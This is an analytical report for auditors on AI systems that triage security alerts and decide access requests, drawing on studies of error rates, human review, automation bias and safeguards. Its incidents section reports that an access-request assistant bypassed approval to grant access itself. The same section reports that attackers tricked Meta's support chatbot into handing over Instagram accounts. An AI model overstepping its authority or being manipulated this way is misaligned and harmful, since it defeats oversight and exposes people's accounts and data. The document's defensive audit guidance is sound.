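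The balanced rule set made fewer errors of both kinds than the model. It answered 74% of the requests the policy grants, which lowers the wrong-refusal rate by 0.74 × 3.3, or about 2.5 percentage points. But with an adjusted threshold, the model made fewer wrong grants than the rules. On Workforce, none of the five rule sets tested did better than the model on both errors. In that case, the better design depends on how many wrong refusals the company would accept to avoid one wrong grant, which no test can determine.

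Auditors need to count referrals to a person separately from grants and refusals. On a policy the researchers wrote, a very cautious model refused only 0.005% of proper requests but sent 76% of them to a person.

### Language models and smartphone permissions

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, researchers from ETH Zurich and Huawei collected 14,682 decisions from 307 smartphone users in the UK and the US. The users decided whether 14 popular apps should have access to their location, contacts, microphone and similar resources. Six language models decided the same 111 cases.

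The models agreed with the majority of users in 75% to 86% of cases, with GPT-4.1 scoring highest. Agreement with individual users was much lower, at 66% for GPT-4o and 67% for Mistral Medium 3, the two models tested on this. A program that refused every request would have matched about 56% of individual decisions, since users refused that share of requests. Agreement with individuals rose to about 70% when the models also received each user's description of their preferences.

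The study shows how the result depends on the reference used to judge decisions. In six of the cases, the app had no good reason to ask, and the researchers expected a refusal, but users refused only 55% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused in all six cases, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused in three. Some of the safest refusals would have counted as errors if the study had judged the models only against users' choices.

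When users disagreed with the model, the researchers also showed them its reasons, and users then accepted the model's answer in 49% of 611 cases. Partly from this result, they estimate the model was right in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of task. That estimate is generous, because they can't tell whether an explanation was correct or merely persuasive.

At one setting, GPT-4o decided 64% of cases and never granted access that the user had refused. The researchers describe this as making no security-relevant errors. At the same setting, 30% of its decisions refused access that the user had allowed.

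These results don't carry over easily to companies. A phone's owner decides about her own data, so her preference is a reasonable standard, but the accountant's preference isn't, because the bank details belong to her colleagues. The models' training covered the popular apps but wouldn't cover a company's own payroll system, a limit the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also assumed that no app was designed to trick the model.

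Company rules also interact more than phone permissions do. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites OrgAccess, a benchmark of invented organisations on which even GPT-4.1 struggled to follow several access rules at once. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test them on its own policy.

### Missing and false information

Learned access control models and the deny rules behind them can both fail when facts about the requester are false or missing. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati cite earlier work that demonstrated attacks on such models. In their own simulation on an invented policy, missing information stopped the deny rules from catching 60% of the requests they should have refused. The model refused most of these anyway, so only about 3% of the requests on the deny list were wrongly granted. An attacker who controlled the model could have gained access on the full 60%.

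An auditor can test how the software handles missing information by submitting a request with an empty department field. The software should refuse the request or send it to a person.

### Wrong grants by AI systems in 2026

The clearest public case of an AI system giving access to the wrong people involves customers, not employees. Attackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts, more than 20,000 of them according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*. Reports disagree on whether two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, protected accounts. Security researchers cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) said it didn't, but according to Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were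 hacked*, the flaw affected accounts that didn't have it turned on.

Telegram users had reportedly discussed the method since March, and Meta announced a fix on 1 June. The abuse lasted for months even though the victims had every reason to complain. A wrong grant inside a company could easily last longer, because usually nobody complains about it.

Another incident at Meta, in March 2026, shows how AI can cause a wrong grant without making the access decision itself. An AI agent posted incorrect technical advice on an internal forum, and an employee followed it. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that, for almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.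 Because a person made the change, an audit limited to automated approvals would miss it.

An agent may also bypass the approval process. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a practitioner describes testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. If an agent does this through a shared administrator account, the log shows what looks like a legitimate grant, but not who wanted it or whether anyone approved it.

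An auditor who samples access requests will never see a permission that was granted without one. To find these grants, she has to list every permission that appeared during the period and match each one to an approved request. Any permission without a match came from outside the approval process, whether a person, a script or an agent created it.

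## Deciding which decisions people must review

A company can't have people check every decision its software makes, because that would bring back the work it bought the software to remove. It can ask people to approve decisions before they take effect, review some of them afterwards, or look only at the cases the software escalates. These arrangements expose different errors, and the number of errors reviewers catch also depends on whether they see the software's decision before making their own.

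### Before, afterwards or only on escalation

The table applies each arrangement to the invented company's 10,000 alerts a day, at five minutes per alert.

| Arrangement | Errors a person can catch | Errors that get past her | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every verdict before it takes effect | Wrong closures and needless escalations | Her own mistakes | 833 hours |
| Review 180 closed alerts afterwards | Wrong closures in the sample | Wrong closures outside the sample | 15 hours |
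| Review escalated alerts only | Needless escalations | All wrong closures | 83 hours |

Approving everything would take 104 analysts. Reviewing the sample would take only two more analysts than the company already has on escalated alerts. The sample will include one of the day's five missed attack alerts only about once every ten days, so reviewing it can measure how often the software is wrong but will rarely stop an attack.

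In the last section's example, the system decides 1,000 access requests a month, with 19 wrong grants and 42 wrong refusals. If each check takes ten minutes, reviewing every decision before it takes effect takes 167 hours. Checking only the 123 refusals takes about 20 hours and can correct all 42 wrong refusals, but none of the wrong grants. Checking the 877 grants afterwards takes another 146 hours and can find all 19 wrong ones, but employees have the access in the meantime.

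Whether a person should review a decision before or after it takes effect depends mostly on how much harm a wrong decision can do before someone reverses it. Someone wrongly given permission to approve payments could approve a fraudulent one within an hour, so a person should review that request in advance. Software can grant read access to a project calendar, and a person can review it later. Aaron Bugal, a security chief at Sophos, made a similar distinction in an interview with PCQuest. He wants a person to be able to stop automated actions that could disrupt users or essential systems, but accepts that software may take some protective steps, such as blocking a user's new sessions, before an investigation ends.

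Software closes more than half of the cases in Sophos's managed service, according to the interview. Bugal considers it especially important to review completed investigations during the first 90 to 180 days. Heavy review makes sense then, but a company that stops reviewing afterwards won't notice if the next version of the model does worse.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono ran the most informative experiment on how analysts respond to a triage tool's mistakes, because he planted mistakes for them to find. He works for Microsoft and tested the company's own phishing triage agent before its general release.

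The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or not malicious, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had found 11 of the 93 to be malicious. Bono's trial had three randomly assigned groups:

- The **control group** (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The **aware group** (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious first, with the agent's verdicts and short rationales.
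- The **blind group** (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without the verdicts and without knowing that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to invent its errors. To create a wrong "not malicious" verdict, he took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and attached a rationale suited to a harmless email of the same kind. Each analyst's queue held five malicious emails, one wrongly labeled "not malicious", and 20 harmless ones, one wrongly labeled malicious. These verdicts match an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails (its recall) and is right in 80% of its malicious verdicts (its precision). Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples are close to these figures.

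Members of the aware group had read that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were correct. Pay for a good-faith effort ranged from $35 to $85, depending on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email counted four times as much as correctly identifying a harmless one.

| Agent's verdict | What the percentage counts | Aware group | Control group |
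|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Analysts who also said malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | Analysts who also said malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | Analysts who also said not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | Analysts who also said not malicious | 46% | 17% |

The control group never saw the verdicts, so its column shows how analysts handled the same kinds of email without the agent's influence. The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and Bono reasonably concludes that analysts did not accept malicious verdicts without checking them. Analysts who saw the verdicts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did.

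Benign verdicts had a much stronger effect. Analysts who saw a malicious email wrongly labeled benign missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Each analyst judged only one such email, so the 95% confidence interval for the 29-point difference is wide, roughly 12 to 46 points, but even a 12-point difference would matter to a SOC.

In the trial's best-known result, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that they review only the emails the agent flags and that the agent is always right, as it was on the 93 emails. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. About one reported email in 8.5 was malicious, so a queue of only malicious emails contains 8.5 times as many per email, even if the analysts work the same way. If the agent had 80% precision and recall,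 the factor would fall to 5.0, or to 3.1 if a fifth of the emails were malicious.

### What people would find among the benign verdicts

Microsoft's product resolves emails that the agent judges harmless. Bono concludes that analysts do not need to see these emails, because analysts mostly agree with the agent and so their review brings little benefit. However, his own figures suggest a larger benefit.

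With an agent that has 80% recall, the share of malicious emails that people end up catching is:

- reviewing malicious verdicts only: 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 70%
- also reviewing benign verdicts, with the verdict shown: 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.54 ≈ 81%
- also reviewing benign verdicts, with the verdict hidden: 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.83 ≈ 87%

The aware group caught 0.54 of the wrongly cleared emails, and the control group caught 0.83. The next table applies the trial's rates to 500 reported emails, 100 of them malicious. The paper labels its times as seconds, but the table treats them as minutes because nobody could open and judge 25 emails in 50 seconds.

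| What analysts review | Malicious emails caught, of 100 | Harmless emails called malicious, of 400 | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious verdicts only | 70 | 11 | 4 |
| Benign verdicts too, shown | 81 | 64 | 17 |
| Benign verdicts too, hidden | 87 | 144 | 20 |
| Everything, without an agent | 82 | 143 | 19 |

When reviewers can see the verdicts, checking the benign ones takes about 12 more hours and catches 11 more malicious emails, or roughly 70 minutes per additional catch. When the verdicts are hidden, each additional catch takes just under an hour. A single successful phishing email can easily cost a company more than that much reviewer time. False alarms are the more serious drawback of hiding verdicts, since the control group called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious.

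The 87% recall figure is also optimistic. If a company hides only the benign verdicts, analysts can infer the agent's decision from the missing label. If it hides all verdicts, analysts lose any help the malicious verdicts gave them, and recall is about 82%, hardly better than with every verdict shown. To get near 87%, the company would need a second queue, reviewed by different analysts, that mixes unlabelled emails the agent judged benign with some it flagged.

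The calculation also assumes that people recognise the agent's real mistakes as easily as the invented ones. Bono made the invented mistakes from emails the agent had classified correctly, and an email that fools the agent may well fool an analyst too. The blind group could have partly tested the effect of hiding verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many of the wrongly cleared emails that group missed.

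When analysts review only malicious verdicts, they also dismiss some that are correct. The agent alone would catch 80 of the 100 malicious emails, but analysts wrongly dismiss about ten of these, leaving about 70. They also remove 9 of the agent's 20 false alarms. A company could reduce these mistakes by requiring a second analyst to agree before anyone dismisses a malicious verdict.

Without the agent, analysts caught 79% of malicious emails by the paper's overall figure (the 82 in the table comes from combining its separate rates). To match 79% while people review only malicious verdicts, the agent would need a recall of 0.79 / 0.88, or about 90%. Microsoft's internal figure is lower, at about 80%. The paper found no statistically significant loss of recall at 80%, but a real loss could easily go undetected in a trial of this size.

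Reviewing every benign verdict makes much less sense where attacks are rare. In the trial, one benign verdict in 20 was wrong, but at the invented company only one closed alert in 1,800 belongs to an attack. Checking all 9,000 alerts closed each day would take 270 hours at 1.8 minutes each, the aware group's pace on harmless emails. If analysts missed 46% of the attacks, they would find fewer than three of the five and spend about 100 hours for each one found. Bono is right that people shouldn't review all benign verdicts at such a company, but they still need to review a sample.

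### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, reports another randomised experiment in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The experiment tested an investigation tool from Dropzone AI with 148 participants who had varying experience of SOC work. Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data, and the Alliance says Dropzone had no influence on the content.

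Each participant investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to Amazon cloud storage and one about failed logins to Microsoft Entra. One group used Dropzone's tool, while the other worked manually with two ordinary security products. Graders compared the answers with reference investigations written by experts. The group with the tool finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

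The size of the gain in accuracy is unclear. In its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) puts it at 22% for the first alert and 29% for the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% against 86% for the first alert and 85% against 81% for the second, which would be relative gains of 13% and 5%. Neither account explains the difference.

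The study provides little evidence on whether people catch a tool's mistakes, because its published results don't include a test with deliberately wrong advice. According to Dropzone AI's own account, both alerts had also already passed triage, so nobody had to notice a wrong closure. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers, but an analyst who copies a conclusion can be just as confident as one who worked it out. Their similar confidence therefore doesn't show that analysts avoided relying on the tool too much, although Virtualization Review presents it that way.

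### Automation bias among experts

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning. A SOC that never checks its closed alerts for attacks is exposed to errors of omission.

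Experts may be less prone to automation bias than the public, but the evidence is mixed. Ziadeh and Knoche found the bias in nine studies but not in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work resembling their own, the bias was much weaker or absent. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target-identification task, then let them revise their answers after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets relied on the advice more appropriately than members of the public of similar age and education.

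Microsoft's trial suggests that reviewers' expertise alone is not a sufficient safeguard. Its participants were professional analysts paid to judge real emails, yet wrong benign verdicts almost tripled their miss rate. However, they were judging another company's mail through a survey form, and might have been more careful with their own employer's.

A more accurate tool can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked a thousand closures without finding a mistake, as is normal at the invented company, has little reason to look carefully at the next one.

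Giving reviewers more time or better explanations does not always reduce over-reliance on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, cites some studies in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and others in which it made them depend less. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A rationale such as "login from a known device" should therefore link directly to the device record. Disagreeing with the AI should also be easy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected AI errors less often when a correction took extra effort. If closing an alert takes one click and reopening it requires a form with eight fields, the form will discourage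 corrections.

### Managers who approve almost everything

In access reviews, managers seem to approve far more than they should. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study of an organisation in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they examined. Ten specialists interviewed for the paper estimated that about 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. If that held in the case study, the review removed at most one excessive permission in 19. The estimate is only an informed guess, and the low revocation rate doesn't prove that managers approved permissions without reading them.

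Managers have reasons to approve access. A manager who removes access that someone needs takes the blame alone, but she shares responsibility for a wrong approval with everyone who approved the same access before. Requiring managers to explain their decisions in writing doesn't necessarily help. One of the specialists recalled a reviewer who typed question marks into every mandatory comment field.

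Baumer and colleagues also tested whether a preselected answer changes what reviewers do. They gave 102 students a one-page description of a fictitious marketing department and a list of 160 permissions, half of them excessive. The software preselected "keep" for one group, "remove" for another and nothing for the third.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Permissions kept | Share of kept permissions that were excessive |
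|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

A perfect reviewer would have kept 50% of the permissions. Preselected answers saved time without significantly changing decision quality. When the researchers regrouped the answers by whether the preselected answer was right, 17.8% of kept permissions were excessive where it was right and 23.8% where it was wrong. Most students therefore didn't simply accept the preselected answers, but one student kept every permission and another removed every permission, each matching the answer preselected for their group.

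Real managers probably do worse than the students, who had all the information they needed and didn't have to take access away from a colleague. Two of the researchers work for Nexis, whose review software the experiment used.

*Rethinking User Access Certifications*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends tracking the share of permissions that each review removes, and suggests that companies consider reviewing less often if few permissions change. Reviewing less often is risky unless someone first checks a sample of the approvals, because a removal rate of 1% could mean either that access is in good order or that managers approve permissions without checking them.

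### Choosing how people review

**Hidden verdicts** work best when the analyst records her own verdict before she sees the software's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this order reduced over-reliance. She can still change her mind, and if the company logs both her answers, an auditor can count how often she abandoned a correct verdict after seeing the software's. This takes longer, as did the access review without preselected answers, so it makes sense to reserve it for sensitive cases. For example, a manager could decide on permission to export bank details without the software's help, while the software preselects "keep" for a harmless utility program.

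Random second reviews are the only part of this process that can find wrong closures across all types of alert. Each day, the invented company could draw 100 closed and 50 escalated alerts at random, remove the verdicts and rationales, and give them to an analyst who hasn't seen them. At five minutes per alert, this takes 12.5 hours a day, and the company would need 54 days to review the 5,400 closures required for a good chance of finding even one miss. Including escalated alerts keeps the analyst from learning that the answer is always "harmless". Adding a few seeded attacks also lets the company measure how often the analyst misses an attack.

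**Override rates** show how often people reject the software's answer:

override rate = verdicts that reviewers changed / verdicts they reviewed

An override rate far below the software's known error rate is a bad sign. If second reviews find that 5% of benign verdicts are wrong and analysts override only 0.5%, the analysts catch at most a tenth of the errors. But a high override rate doesn't prove careful work. In Microsoft's trial, the aware group overrode about 16% of benign verdicts, and only about one in six of those overrides was right. A company therefore needs someone to check a sample of the overrides, and should count overrides that reopen alerts separately from those that close them.

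**Time per decision** can reveal reviews that were too fast to have been done properly. In the experiment by Baumer and colleagues, six participants reviewed 160 permissions in six minutes or less, about two seconds each. They averaged 77% on a measure of how well the final permissions matched the policy, compared with 91% for all participants. They would have scored 87% by leaving the list untouched. Time did not predict quality across the whole group, so a company shouldn't reward reviewers for being slow. The researchers suggest asking another person to check suspiciously fast reviews, since a quick reviewer may still be right.

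The length of analysts' notes is a less reliable sign of how complete their investigations are when they use AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* treats shrinking notes as a warning sign because, between the two alerts, the steps written by the manual group became 27% shorter and the completeness of its investigations fell by 29%. The group using Dropzone's AI tool wrote as much as before or slightly more, but the completeness of its investigations still fell by 16%.

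## Building checks into the decision system

A company can also limit errors by building safeguards into the software. Each safeguard guarantees less than its name suggests, and most of the published evidence comes from simulations or recorded data, not live use.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold | The lowest expected cost, if the probabilities and costs are right | Simulation |
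| Abstention | A person decides the cases the software is unsure about | Tests on public and invented policies |
| Separate challenger and judge | A fixed order of steps, but not a correct verdict | Replayed recordings |
| Deny rule | No grant of a request it names, if the facts are right | A proof and tests on public policies |
| Automatic expiry | An end date for every grant, right or wrong | Product descriptions |
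| Release test | The new version passed the chosen cases | Recorded alerts from a real SOC |

### When an alert is worth a review

A company should escalate an alert when closing it would cost more on average than reviewing it. Let p be the probability that the alert belongs to an attack. Closing the alert causes a miss with probability p, and escalating it causes a needless review with probability 1 − p. Escalation is cheaper when

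p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a needless review

which rearranges to

p > cost of a needless review / (cost of a needless review + cost of a miss)

Suppose a needless review costs a company $5 of an analyst's time and a missed threat costs $1,000 on average. The system should then send an alert to an analyst whenever the chance that it is a real threat exceeds 5 / 1,005, or about 0.5%. Even an alert that is 99% likely to be harmless should therefore go to an analyst.

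An auditor can use the rule to check an existing threshold. In the stratified sample of closed alerts, 90 (1%) of the 9,000 closures near the model's threshold belonged to attacks. Reviewing all 9,000 would have cost about $45,000 and avoided $90,000 in misses, so the company's threshold is too high. In practice, the auditor would know only that 10 of the 1,000 closures she reviewed were misses. That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, so she could conclude only that the threshold is probably too high.

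The rule's weak point is that nobody knows the cost of a miss. At $100,000 per miss, the threshold falls to 0.005%, and the company would have to review nearly everything. At $100, it rises to almost 5%. The auditor should ask who chose the cost figure and how many more alerts would go to analysts if it were ten times higher. The rule also depends on analysts having time for every escalated alert and recognising the attacks among them.

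### Probabilities that don't mean what they say

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the alerts scored at 2% belong to attacks. Suppose a model scores 1,000 alerts at 0.2%, but 20 of them (2%) are attack-related. The rule closes them all, which saves $4,900 in needless reviews but costs $20,000 in misses.

Training data is a common cause of poor calibration. A model trained on equal numbers of attack-related and harmless alerts will score an average alert at about 50%, although only 0.5% of alerts at the invented company are attack-related. With a threshold of 0.5%, it would escalate almost everything. The SOC manager would probably raise the threshold until the queue looked manageable, and the threshold would then no longer be based on costs.

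A score may also measure something other than the probability of an attack. AACT's score estimates whether an analyst would investigate the alert. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* found that analysts can disagree widely about whether to investigate an alert.

To check calibration, the auditor groups reviewed alerts by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its alerts that were attacks. This takes many reviews when thresholds are low, because attacks are rare among alerts scored near them. Among 1,000 alerts correctly scored at 0.5%, she should expect five attacks, but anything from one to ten would be unsurprising.

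Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, proposed showing analysts a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation that accounts for how bad each type of error is. They assumed that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which sets the probability threshold at 1/11, or 9.1%. They compared three displays using two classifiers and a public network traffic dataset.

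| Display | Escalate at | Missed, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Missed, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw probability | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated, with costs | 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The proposed display cut the total cost of errors by 83% for logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, compared with the verdict-only display. But the analysts were simulated and applied the threshold in each row, so the experiment mostly confirms that a lower threshold misses fewer attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir also changed the calibration and the threshold together, so the contribution of calibration is unknown. They planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but left it for future work.

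Their safety rule also has no effect. It escalates alerts with high uncertainty even if they fall below the 9.1% threshold, but it defines high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, so every alert it covers is already far above the threshold. An alert at 9%, where the decision is close, gets the label "low uncertainty". An auditor can expose a rule like this by asking for one alert whose outcome it changed.

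### Letting the software abstain

Software abstains when it leaves a case for a person to decide. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on the trade-off between errors and abstentions to a 1970 paper by Chow. *READY or Not* (2026) describes it as a trade-off between coverage (the share of cases the software decides) and the error rate among those cases.

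In triage, an alert goes to the same queue whether the software abstains or escalates. Abstention matters more when the software can also act on an alert. For example, the invented company could let the software close alerts scored below 0.5%, disable the account for those scored above 95%, and leave the rest to an analyst.

Abstention doesn't protect against confident mistakes. If the software gives a stolen login a score of 0.1%, it closes the alert without referring it to a person. The auditor should therefore plant attacks that look ordinary as well as ambiguous ones. She should also ask for the coverage along with the error rate, because software that refers every case to a person makes no errors of its own.

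### AIDA's investigator, challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after finding that agents closed alerts on the strength of empty searches and often made their verdicts worse when they reviewed them. AIDA handles an alert in these steps:

1. The Strategist, which acts as investigator, reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program without a language model, runs each search and records whether it returned records, returned nothing or failed.
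3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
4. The Adversary, which acts as challenger, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for gaps that could change it.
5. The Judge gives the final verdict or orders another round to fill a specific gap. After three rounds it has to decide.

Every step adds an entry to an append-only ledger, which the agents can extend but not overwrite.

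AIDA requires more evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate, while closing requires either evidence of a harmless cause or an investigation complete enough to justify it. In the case of the accountant's login from Oslo, a record of her VPN connecting through Oslo might be enough to close the alert, but a search that found no other suspicious activity would not be.

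The program enforces the order of the steps and the format of each output, but the standard of evidence exists only in the instructions to the language models, which may not follow them. The Judge's instructions also allow it to close an alert that shows no sign of attack tools or unusual behaviour. An alert about a thief using the accountant's own laptop could well meet that condition.

On ALERT-BENCH, AIDA missed 7 of 225 attack alerts (3.1%), compared with 40.4% for the best of the five simpler methods. It escalated 230 alerts, of which only 12 were harmless. Those 230 were 18.4% of all alerts, a high share because the benchmark contains so many attacks. With the same error rates, AIDA would escalate about 165 of the invented company's 10,000 daily alerts, or 1.7%. At the published $0.109 per alert, processing all 10,000 would cost the company about $1,090 a day.

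The 3.1% mostly reflects web-server scans. AIDA missed four of the five alerts from other kinds of attack. On a second recording with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20, but with so small a sample the true miss rate could still be above 20%. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 separate alerts from the first recording, so the instructions may work better on that network than on others.

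### What the judge adds

Tsegai and colleagues also removed one or two roles at a time and ran each version on 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Version | Who decides | Attack alerts missed, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | Strategist | 4 | 5 |
| Without the Judge | Adversary | 3 | 9 |
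| Without the Adversary | Judge | 2 | 4 |
| Full AIDA | Judge | 4 | 1 |

Adding the Judge reduced needless escalations from nine to one and raised the F1 score from 0.895 to 0.952, the only statistically significant difference from the full version. It did not reduce misses, although AIDA's designers were mainly worried about wrong closures. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly cancelling a needless escalation. It never overturned a decision to close an alert about a real attack.

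If a miss is treated as 200 times as bad as a needless review, the version without the Adversary does best, and it uses less than half as much computation as full AIDA. But a difference of two missed alerts could easily be chance. Most of the protection against misses seems to come from the investigation itself, since the Strategist alone missed only 7% of these attack alerts. In the main test, AIDA, unlike the simpler methods, searched more before closing an alert (4.8 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.3).

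The ledger and the Strategist's committed verdict help an auditor most. They let her see which searches failed, what the agent concluded before anyone challenged it, and why the verdict changed. The Adversary and the Judge mainly affect accuracy, although their objections can point her to weak cases.

She can test the ledger in three ways:

- She looks up a sample of the cited records in the SIEM to confirm that they exist and support the claim.
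- She cuts the connection to the logs during a test alert. The ledger should record a failed search, not an empty one.
- She tries to alter an old entry from an administrator's account, because a rule that binds the agents doesn't necessarily bind people with access to the storage.

Even an intact ledger doesn't prove that the Judge's stated reasons produced its verdict, so the auditor still has to test them by changing one fact and rerunning the case. Nobody has yet tested how analysts use the ledger. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA only on replayed recordings and recommend using it to support analysts, not replace them.

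### Deny rules after the model

For access requests, deny rules that run after the model give the firmest guarantee. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati prove that a system with such rules never grants a request that a deny rule covers, even if an attacker controls the model. The proof assumes that the system has the right facts about the request and that the rules run every time. If no rule covers a request, the system follows the model's decision, even when that decision is wrong. For example, a rule that refuses exports of bank details by the sales department can't stop the model from wrongly letting the accountant export them.

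In the researchers' measurements on the public E-Document policy, the model alone granted 41% of the requests that the checked deny rules cover, and with the rules in place it granted none. But those rules cover only 4.2% of all possible requests, so the overall rate of wrong grants barely fell.

A statistical gate can check requests that no rule covers. It sets the approval threshold using past requests that the company should have refused, so that on average no more than 1% of improper requests get through. In the researchers' tests, the gate met this target on both policies, but it blocked 70% of proper requests under E-Document and 22% under Workforce. It still granted about 0.2% of the requests covered by the deny rules, because the 1% limit is only an average. That average may not hold if new requests differ from those used to set the threshold.

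To test deny rules, an auditor can replace the model with a program that approves everything. She then sends requests covered by the rules through every available route, including the request form, administrators' scripts and any AI agent that can grant access. A single grant means some route bypasses the rules. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati ran a similar test on an invented policy. They paired each of 5,578 requests covered by the rules with each of the model's five possible answers, and no pairing led to a grant.

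The auditor should repeat the test whenever the policy changes. In a simulation with an outdated policy, about 15% of the requests that the deny rules should have stopped got through. Deny rules are widely used, for example in access policies on Amazon's cloud, but the researchers had no logs from a company that runs them behind a learned model.

### Expiry and referral to a person

A time-limited grant ends on a set date unless someone renews it. At 19 wrong grants a month, the invented company would accumulate 228 in a year if nobody removed any. With a 30-day limit, only about 19 would be active at any time. The limit doesn't help if managers renew access without checking, and it comes too late for permissions such as approving payments, which can be misused before the grant ends. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati sensibly count temporary access as a grant, so their deny rules block it too.

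Access that continues past its end date is a silent error, so the auditor should list all permissions past that date and check whether any still work. She should also sign in with a test account shortly before its access expires and try to use it afterwards, since an open session may outlast the permission. A brief search found no published measurement of how much automatic expiry reduces wrong access in practice.

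The software can also refer a request to a person, which makes sense if the delay costs much less than a wrong refusal. On the invented policy, one of the researchers' models wrongly refused 3.4% of proper requests and referred another 20%. A design that combined the model with mined rules and deny rules refused 7.7% and referred none. Both kept wrong grants below 2%. Referral is the better choice when

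20% × cost of a referral < (7.7% − 3.4%) × cost of a wrong refusal

or when a referral costs less than about 21% of a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal costs an employee a working day, a referral that takes an hour is worthwhile, but one that takes half a day isn't.

### Introducing and replacing a model

A company can test a new model on live alerts by recording its verdicts while the current software keeps making the decisions. If analysts confirm 1,350 attack alerts in 30 days and the new model would have closed 54 of them, the company knows before switching that the model would miss 4% of the attacks the company now catches. Analysts should also review alerts that the new model would escalate but the current software closes, because these may include attacks the company has been missing. The trial also needs planted attacks, because these comparisons don't reveal attacks whose alerts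 both systems would close.

In a staged rollout, the new model first decides only a small share of cases. If it handles 5% of the invented company's alerts, it receives two or three attack alerts a day. Even with a miss rate of 30%, it would miss fewer than one a day, compared with 15 if it handled everything. But the problem can easily go unnoticed at this scale. In a week the model would miss about five attack alerts, compared with about two at the old rate of 10%, and nobody would report either number. Reviewing all of its roughly 450 daily closures would take about 38 hours a day, so checking it with planted attacks would probably take less time.

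Rolling back to the old model doesn't undo the new one's decisions. A faulty model that ran for three days would have closed about 27,000 alerts. The company should run the old version on those alerts and send analysts the ones it would have escalated. For an access model, the company has to recheck every grant the faulty version made. The auditor can ask for a rehearsal of the rollback and confirm that it restores the old instructions and thresholds along with the model.

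The system should be tested again after every model update, even if nothing else has changed. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five other language models on the same 300 alerts, with the same roles and rules. The models missed between 0 and 49 of the 54 attack alerts. Model size was a poor predictor of misses, since a model with 9 billion parameters missed 4 and one with 120 billion missed 21.

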